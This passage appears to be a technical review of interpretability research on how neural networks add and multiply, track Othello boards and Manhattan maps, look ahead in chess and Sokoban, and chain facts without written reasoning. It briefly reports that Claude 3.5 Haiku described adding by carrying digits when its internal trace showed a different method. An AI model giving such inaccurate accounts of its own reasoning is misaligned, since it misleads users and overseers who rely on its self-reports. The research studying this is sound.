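Two experiments tested whether the models' answers depend on these rules. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off neurons from all the rules that should apply to each problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. This is strong evidence that the models use the rules, because the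 researchers chose the neurons from the rules alone, without measuring which ones mattered for each problem.

Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had more rule neurons associated with them, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes do not come from a lack of applicable rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support, either because some failed to activate when they should have or because they raised the correct number's score too little.

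Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also follow the rules over time. They started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and ended at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually, and at each checkpoint the rules that were also in the final set accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total contribution of all the rules. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced, and no sudden change like the one in Nanda and colleagues' networks. What the model did before step 23,000 is unknown.

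### 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model with one made of "features", which play the role of neurons but are easier to interpret, and followed how the features affect one another.

The trace for 36 + 59 splits into two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other handles only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

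At school, children add the last digits first and carry the 1 to the tens, so they can't finish the tens until they have added the last digits. The model doesn't need to work in this order because its rough estimate of the sum already includes whatever the last digits contribute. However, the estimate must be accurate to within about five. If it had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

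The researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The paths are therefore real, but the trace does not fully capture how they work.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace did not show this procedure. The model had probably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

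The table-like features for last digits also have a mathematical explanation. Suppose a neuron adds up one contribution from each number and activates when the total is positive. If it activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also activate for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, because these two pairs together contain the same four contributions as the first two. So no such neuron can detect "the sum is 5". The network needs an intermediate stage that recognizes particular combinations, which means it needs at least two stages in a row.

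### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a different description of how models add, based on how they represent numbers. It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0 percent.

In all three, the representation of a number combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add by the Clock method on these circles. For 36 + 59, the angles would be as follows:

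| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle that repeats every 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart.

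To check that the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the activations for the first number with a fitted helix, which depends on just nine quantities. In GPT-J, inserting the true activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34, while inserting the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, where a generic summary of the activations that didn't assume a helix worked better.

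In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the final position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the middle blocks get from the two input helices to the helix for the sum. They suspect the blocks use trigonometric identities, as the small networks do, but say the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

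### One circuit or two?

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, so a bundle of heuristics and a Clock must at least coexist in these models. For addition, the two descriptions largely overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to an important neuron in GPT-J is roughly a sum of waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that activates only near the top of a wave with period 10 responds to one last digit, which makes it a digit rule in Nikankin and colleagues' classification. If the wave has period 100, the neuron responds to a range of values. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both descriptions. The small circles supply the last digit, and the largest circle and the line supply the rough size.

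Both accounts also describe a model that adds up several contributions to reach an answer and does worse when one is missing. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the contributions come from five circles and follow a single formula for all pairs of numbers, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' rules sometimes fail to activate when they should.

Some evidence still favours the looser description. The rules Nikankin and colleagues found include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, which are not periods of the helix. Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for numbers that begin with certain digits do not fit the helix neatly either. GPT-J also gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which an exact Clock would not do, though a noisy one might.

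Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the middle layers combine the two numbers, so how the layers do this remains an open question. They may multiply sines and cosines, which would give these models a general method with a noisy read-out. They may instead look up combinations such as "6 and 9", as the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, in which case the circles are a convenient way to store numbers and the addition is a set of memorized cases. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart using numbers below 100, because there are only 100 pairs of digits and text contains all of them many times.

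### Symbols, words and code

If the rules depended on how a problem is written, a model would need separate sets for "7 × 8 =", for a word problem and for a line of Python. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They listed the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists.

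The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer were enough to restore nearly full performance when the researchers neutralized the other neurons in the later layers.

Naganna and colleagues also collected problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit and not from the use of different circuits. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The copied neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, so copying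 their activations may simply supply the correct answer. The result shows that the final stage works the same way across formats, but the original error could still have arisen in an earlier part that differs between them.

The neurons also do not all keep exactly the same role. Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent were assigned the same set of rule types in all three formats, with 53.9 percent for addition and 20.1 percent for multiplication. Most of the others had partly overlapping sets, since a neuron can follow several rules.

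### Why multiplication is harder

The format greatly affected multiplication accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 2,520 products below 1,000, with no written working.

| Model | Symbols | Words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 49.0 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 96.9 |

A model that scores low in one format may therefore still be able to compute the product. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do without written steps.

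Researchers have used long multiplication to test multi-step reasoning for several years. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented it as a graph of small steps. They argued that the transformers of the time matched parts of the graph to parts they had seen in training, which they called subgraph matching, instead of learning the general procedure. Such a model does well on products made of familiar pieces but fails as the graph grows and more of it is new.

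The middle digits show what makes the task difficult. In 1234 × 5678, the thousands digit comes from four smaller products and a carry:

4 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 + 6 = 66

The digit is therefore 6, with 6 to carry. The calculation uses all eight digits of the two numbers, and the carry of 6 also depends on the columns to the right. But TC0 circuits can multiply numbers of any length in a fixed number of layers, so the depth limit does not explain why training fails.

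*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to how they are trained. The paper examines a transformer that learned multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, in which the model first learns to write out the intermediate steps, and training then gradually removes them until the model gives the answer directly. The trained network had learned to combine the distant digits that each digit of the answer depends on. Networks given ordinary next-token training did not learn these connections. The paper also shows that building in a suitable bias can help, but presents this only as a simple example for this task.

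This resembles the star-graph experiments, where networks with enough layers failed to find a path until training included easier versions of the problem. Written steps probably serve as the easier versions here. Each step depends on only a few digits, so the network can learn it separately before it has to do the whole calculation internally.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves long-range connections only because numbers are written in a single line. If the products of individual digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating a local rule. The result shows how simple the procedure is, but the setup changes the problem in two ways. The grid puts the right digits next to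 each other, and repeating the rule allows as many sequential steps as the calculation needs. A language model that reads numbers as text and answers in one forward pass has neither advantage, so it still has to connect distant digits.

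## Looking for search inside networks trained on games and maps

Networks trained on Othello moves and planetary orbits show little sign of searching internally, but their training did little to reward it. A chess network does represent some of its own later moves, and a recurrent network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban forms plans that predict its actions about 50 steps in advance.

### Local rules for an Othello board

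In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc captures any unbroken line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every move must capture at least one disc. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. Its input is only the list of moves, so it has to compute the board position from them, which makes the task a form of state tracking.

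Lin and colleagues (2024) found that OthelloGPT works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives an example from their work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc on A4 can capture B4 and C4 if the player already holds D4. But the move may instead have captured discs along a diagonal, and other rules then have to outweigh this one. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 recognize patterns that make particular moves legal, and interventions confirmed that the network relies on these neurons. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that OthelloGPT has only a bundle of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also has a compact algorithm.

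A large enough bundle of shortcuts can be very reliable. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two Othello models by sometimes replacing their chosen moves with other legal ones. The model trained on synthetic games still made almost no illegal moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Neither result is evidence about search. Moves in the synthetic games were picked at random from the legal ones, so a network gains nothing by comparing their consequences.

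### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers to give taxi directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". Some models learned from shortest paths, some from "noisy" shortest paths (computed after randomly altering street lengths) and some from random walks. When the model trained on shortest paths gave routes between new pairs of points, 97 percent of them were the shortest possible.

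Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, but this is a weak test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would pick a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

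They also introduced detours, replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

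Finally, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much better, so random errors alone could not explain the result. They concluded that the models were far from recovering the street map.

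Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the models' activations and reached a different conclusion about the model trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's current intersection from that model's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at an intersection next to its goal, the model usually chose the turn that led to the goal from there. Given an intersection and a legal move, they could also predict the next intersection from the activations 89.2 percent of the time.

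The model has trouble keeping track of where it is on this map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak signal for one can activate another. This happens mostly on long rides. In training, rides typically started nine moves from their goal, but in the map-drawing test the median distance was 32. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The repair was partial, since the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

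By the same measure, only 12.7 percent of intersections were readable in the shortest-path model and 17.1 percent in the noisy one. The noisy model had as many layers and weights as the random-walk model, so size does not explain the difference between them. Random walks visit the same intersections in many more ways, and there were more of them (91 million sequences, compared with 31 million noisy paths).

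Even the model with a good map does not appear to search it. It uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which raises the scores of turns that lead that way. With the compass removed, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals. Heading roughly towards the goal is a rule of thumb that works well on Manhattan's regular streets.

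In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), adding layers improved results on this task substantially, while using wider vectors made almost no difference. This fits the evidence on state tracking, since the model has to follow the taxi's position through a long list of moves.

### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further on a small dataset that gave the gravitational force at each point. A model that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have needed few examples to learn to predict the force.

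The model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, the formula they found looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the part of the data they used. They concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. In Othello, the same kind of test suggested that models group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the board.

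The model may have had a general method for predicting orbits even though it failed the force test. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network could therefore do the original training task without computing a force, by fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing along it, as Kepler did before anyone knew the law of gravity.

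Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the model received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin its own token, so at first the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear read-out of the tokens still explained only about 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such distorted coordinates.

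They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. With a long input window, the network then fitted ellipses. With a window covering only the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r is the position and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two past positions are too few to determine an ellipse directly, so the network has to work out the acceleration. The same kind of network therefore learned either Kepler's method or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it could see.

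### Chess learned from an engine

Looking ahead matters much more in chess, since a move that seems bad may win two turns later. Traditional chess engines such as Stockfish examine huge numbers of continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a transformer could learn to do without. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

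To play, the network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass, about 30 in a typical position, and an ordinary program outside the network picks the move with the highest score. Against human players on the website Lichess, the system reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The next table shows how it compared with other systems in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles.

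| System | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | no | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8 |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6 |

The version of Stockfish in the table supplied the training data. The transformer's rating was 412 points lower, so the usual rating formula predicts that it would score about 9 percent of the points in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

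Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network cannot have memorized most of the answers. But its results don't show whether it looks ahead internally or judges positions by their appearance. If each layer examined one more move, extra layers should keep helping. Small networks with the same number of weights solved 79.5 percent of the puzzles when they had eight layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. This is only weak evidence against layer-by-layer search, because the deeper networks were also narrower.

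### A move two turns ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a 15-layer transformer that represents each square of the board as one position in its input sequence. Leela normally combines the network with a search program, but the paper studies a single forward pass without the search program.

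Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 while it is choosing the knight move.

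For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the strong network's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the changed square and the squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

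They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight that connects those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random weights.

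This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move, at least in puzzles like these. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they chose difficult positions that it solves. The network may also have learned to recognize a common checkmating pattern, which is simpler than following the moves in order. The mating square would then matter because it is part of the pattern.

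Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and found traces of the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. The same attention head carried information about the third and fifth moves when the squares were related in the same way, which suggests that the mechanism is not tied to one point in the sequence. Cruz also studied puzzles in which the network was undecided between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network compares alternatives, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

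### When look-ahead loses

A network can represent the right continuation and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activations from the same Leela network into its output stage to see which move the network would choose at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

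The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. The third move's square was unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the puzzles the network solved. But the last layers shifted towards safer moves, and in 68.3 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to give the opponent's threats less weight, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The same adjustment raised its score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, but also caused some new mistakes.

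When the researchers ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets on these positions, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective did not require the network's preference for safety here. The network had probably learned that safe moves are usually better, and it applied this to unusual positions where they are not.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability to 91.7 percent. A reliable check of each move's immediate result would not have depended on that pawn.

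Lin and colleagues also compared the internal features behind the network's two highest-scoring moves in many positions. On average, only about 7 percent of the features in the two sets belonged to both. They describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. However, the network scores each move from the final vectors at that move's starting and ending squares, so the two sets should differ somewhat even if the network only applies different rules to different moves.

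### A Sokoban agent that plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. Guez and colleagues built a recurrent network for such puzzles in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They gave it no planning procedure and trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to rewards. The network runs the same stack of modules several times for each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. With three modules and two runs, it makes six updates per move.

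Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find plans in the network's activations and traced how these plans formed. Changing the plans changed what the agent did, so they are not just a by-product of its decisions. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting.

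Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent sometimes gives itself this extra computation by walking in circles at the start of a level. This changes nothing on the board but lets the network run more times. The agent's plan becomes longer and more accurate over these first few steps, and training rewards the habit. The researchers also got the network to work on much larger puzzles than those it was trained on.

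Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has a set of grids laid over the board, each standing for pushing a box in one direction. A high value on a square in the "right" grid means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. That push would move the box to the next square, so the network's weights carry the activation one square further along. This extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At obstacles the network stores negative values, which should stop a path from running through them.

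Bush and colleagues compare the procedure to a search that works from both ends in parallel. Like the path-merging in small transformers, it builds many pieces of a path at once instead of trying complete routes one at a time. But this network also encodes what each push does to a box, and it can keep improving a plan before making a move.

### Why the results differ

The training signal probably explains much of the difference. Leela's network and the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned to predict the results of an engine's search, which often depend on later moves. OthelloGPT did not have to find good moves, and the orbit model could do well by continuing a curve. A network can learn to search without copying a search, though, since the Sokoban agent learned from rewards alone.

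A network can look a few moves ahead without recurrence, as Leela's does in 15 layers, but recurrence may matter for longer plans. The evidence of look-ahead in Leela fades at about the seventh move, while the Sokoban agent plans much further and can improve a plan by taking more time. However, 50 steps in Sokoban are not comparable to 50 moves in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent and many of its steps only walk the player into place or push a box further along a path.

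What researchers found also depended on how closely they looked. The random-walk taxi model seemed to have an incoherent map until Beckmann and colleagues examined its activations. Nobody has published a similar examination of Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, and so may also have learned to look ahead.

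None of these experiments changes only one of the three factors. One useful test would be to train the OthelloGPT architecture to win rather than to predict random legal moves, then look for later moves in its activations. Another would be to train two chess networks on the same engine scores, one with ordinary layers and one that can repeat its layers, and compare how far ahead each can look.

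## How many unwritten steps large language models can take

A large language model that answers without a chain of thought can do only what fits into a forward pass. The number of steps it can take depends heavily on the task. In tests from 2026, GPT-5.4 found paths seven steps long, while Gemini 3 Pro often combined two remembered facts, sometimes three, and almost never four. On competition mathematics, the strongest model tested in late 2026 did much better than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

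### Training on one depth at a time

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses the star graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan, in which the goal is at the end of one of several equally long arms. The model outputs only the first node of the arm that leads to the goal, so it has no earlier nodes of the answer to copy from. Each model was trained on arms of only one length, so its training included no easier versions of the problem, and it was rewarded only for the final answer.

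The depth of a star is the number of connections from the start to the goal. At depth 2, the first node is next to the goal, so a single look-up gives the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore began at depth 3. To compare stars with different numbers of arms, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing among k arms scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

They tested stars with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. A model passed a depth if, for at least one of these numbers, guessing had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring as well. A model can pass without being reliable, since 26 correct answers out of 100 are enough with ten arms.

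| Model | Training examples | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none, but three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer started from random weights, while the Qwen models and GPT-4o had already been trained on ordinary text. OpenAI does not let outsiders train GPT-5.4 further, so the researchers could only prompt it, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Its result of seven steps is therefore a lower bound on what it might achieve with training.

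Having too few layers does not explain the small transformer's limit. It had eight layers, and versions with 16 and 32 also failed at depth 4, as did wider versions and versions with more attention heads. Graph size does not explain the failures either. GPT-4o solved stars with ten arms of depth 3, which have 31 nodes, but failed on stars with two arms of depth 6, which have only 13.

The limits are less sharp than the table suggests. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of arms except four. If depth alone set the limit, two arms would not be harder than five. Whether training finds a method seems to depend partly on luck, so repeated training runs might succeed at greater depths.

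The test also underrates GPT-5.4 without solved examples, which officially passed only depth 5. At depth 6, it scored above chance for all five numbers of arms, but with 100 questions each, no single score was high enough to pass. Across all five, it got about 207 of 500 questions right, while guessing would give about 138. That difference is very unlikely to be luck.

### Two stages of learning

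The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which raised its accuracy to 1 in k. It stayed at that level until it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. When it memorized, its training loss kept falling while its loss on new graphs rose.

More arms slowed the first stage, and with ten arms the small transformer never completed it. Longer arms affected only the second stage. The large models always completed the first stage and failed only in the second. This is why larger models did much better with many arms but only slightly better with long ones.

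When the small transformer succeeded on stars with three or more arms, its attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the start. Early layers attended to the goal and later layers to connections closer to the start, which suggests the network traced the arm backwards. On stars it failed to solve, its attention was spread about evenly over the arms. Xu and colleagues did not alter the attention to test whether the network depended on this pattern, so their evidence is weaker than that from Brinkmann and colleagues' patching experiments on trees.

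### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models could carry out longer plans than they could learn from directly. No large model trained at depth 6, 7 or 8 did better than guessing, but Qwen3-32B, trained only at depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8. (One passage reports that GPT-4o succeeded four steps beyond its training depth, which would be depth 9, but the paper gives 8 as the overall limit.) Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish discovering a strategy from executing it. A model trained at depth 6 can fail to discover a strategy it could have executed.

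There is a separate limit on how many steps a model can execute. Qwen2.5-7B did not succeed beyond its training depth of 3. In 95 percent of its errors, it chose a node on the correct arm other than the first one, apparently because it worked back from the goal and stopped too soon.

Writing out the steps removed both limits at the depths tested. When the researchers trained the Qwen models to write out the path from the goal back to the first node, the models learned within about 20 training updates and were almost perfect even at depth 20. Each written node takes only one look-up, and training corrects each node separately.

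The researchers also taught the small transformer to write the path, then removed the written nodes one at a time until only the answer remained. On stars with two arms, it could then solve depth 6 without writing, twice the depth it had reached by direct training. With three or more arms, it still failed at depth 4. So with two arms, the network has the capacity for a longer plan than direct training taught it, but the experiment does not show the same for stars with more arms.

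This distinction helps to explain why the networks of Saparov and colleagues got so much further when trained on balanced data. The easy problems in that data let a network learn the method one part at a time, whereas a network trained only at depth 6 has to learn it all at once. The comparison isn't clean, because their networks were also trained on far more examples and were not limited to passing information forwards.

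It is less clear what the limits mean for ordinary training. Xu and colleagues argue that models may have to write out complex plans, which would let people monitor them. But ordinary text contains problems of many depths, so it may be closer to balanced data than to stars of a single length. GPT-4o beat guessing at depth 4 before any training on stars, and it reached depth 5 after only 100 examples. It can't have discovered the whole method from those examples, so it must have learned most of it in pretraining.

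### Chains of remembered facts

In a star graph, everything the model needs is in the prompt. Multi-hop recall instead requires the model to combine facts stored in its weights. An example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model first has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. In the notation of *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), each fact is a function that leads from one entity to the next:

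e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)

A k-hop question applies k such functions in a row. According to the paper, it is unclear whether language models take the hops separately or store some combined relations directly.

A model may therefore answer a multi-step question correctly without working through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" simply because texts often mention Johansson and the country together. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

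Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such associations by inventing facts and training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on them. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

One possible reason is where a model stores a fact. The model has to find the first fact before it can look up the second, so the second look-up must happen in a later layer. Training on isolated facts does not push a model to store them in those later layers. Real facts appear in many contexts, which may lead the model to store them in more layers. If this is right, a looped model should have less difficulty, since it can use the same layers again.

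Two-hop reasoning also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly pretrained models on birth years they could find only through another person. Every model scored at least 99.1 percent on the one-hop version, but most were near chance on two hops. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Much larger models may well do better.

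### Two hops, three hops, four

Larger models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions whose subject and answer have little to do with each other. One question requires naming the flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score under 5 percent.

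The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "filler" columns, the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which have nothing to do with the question.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed only 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. No model did clearly better than chance on four.

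Missing knowledge is not the main cause of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Accuracy also drops more sharply at four hops than it would if the errors at each hop were independent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with filler at three hops was about 0.57 times its accuracy at two. The same ratio would give 19 percent at four hops, well above chance. The model may run out of layers in which it can still look up a fact.

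Recalling facts seems to be the hard part of each hop. When Greenblatt repeated the problem and put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, Opus 4.5 only had to match text, and it solved every two- and three-hop problem and over 75 percent of the four-hop ones.

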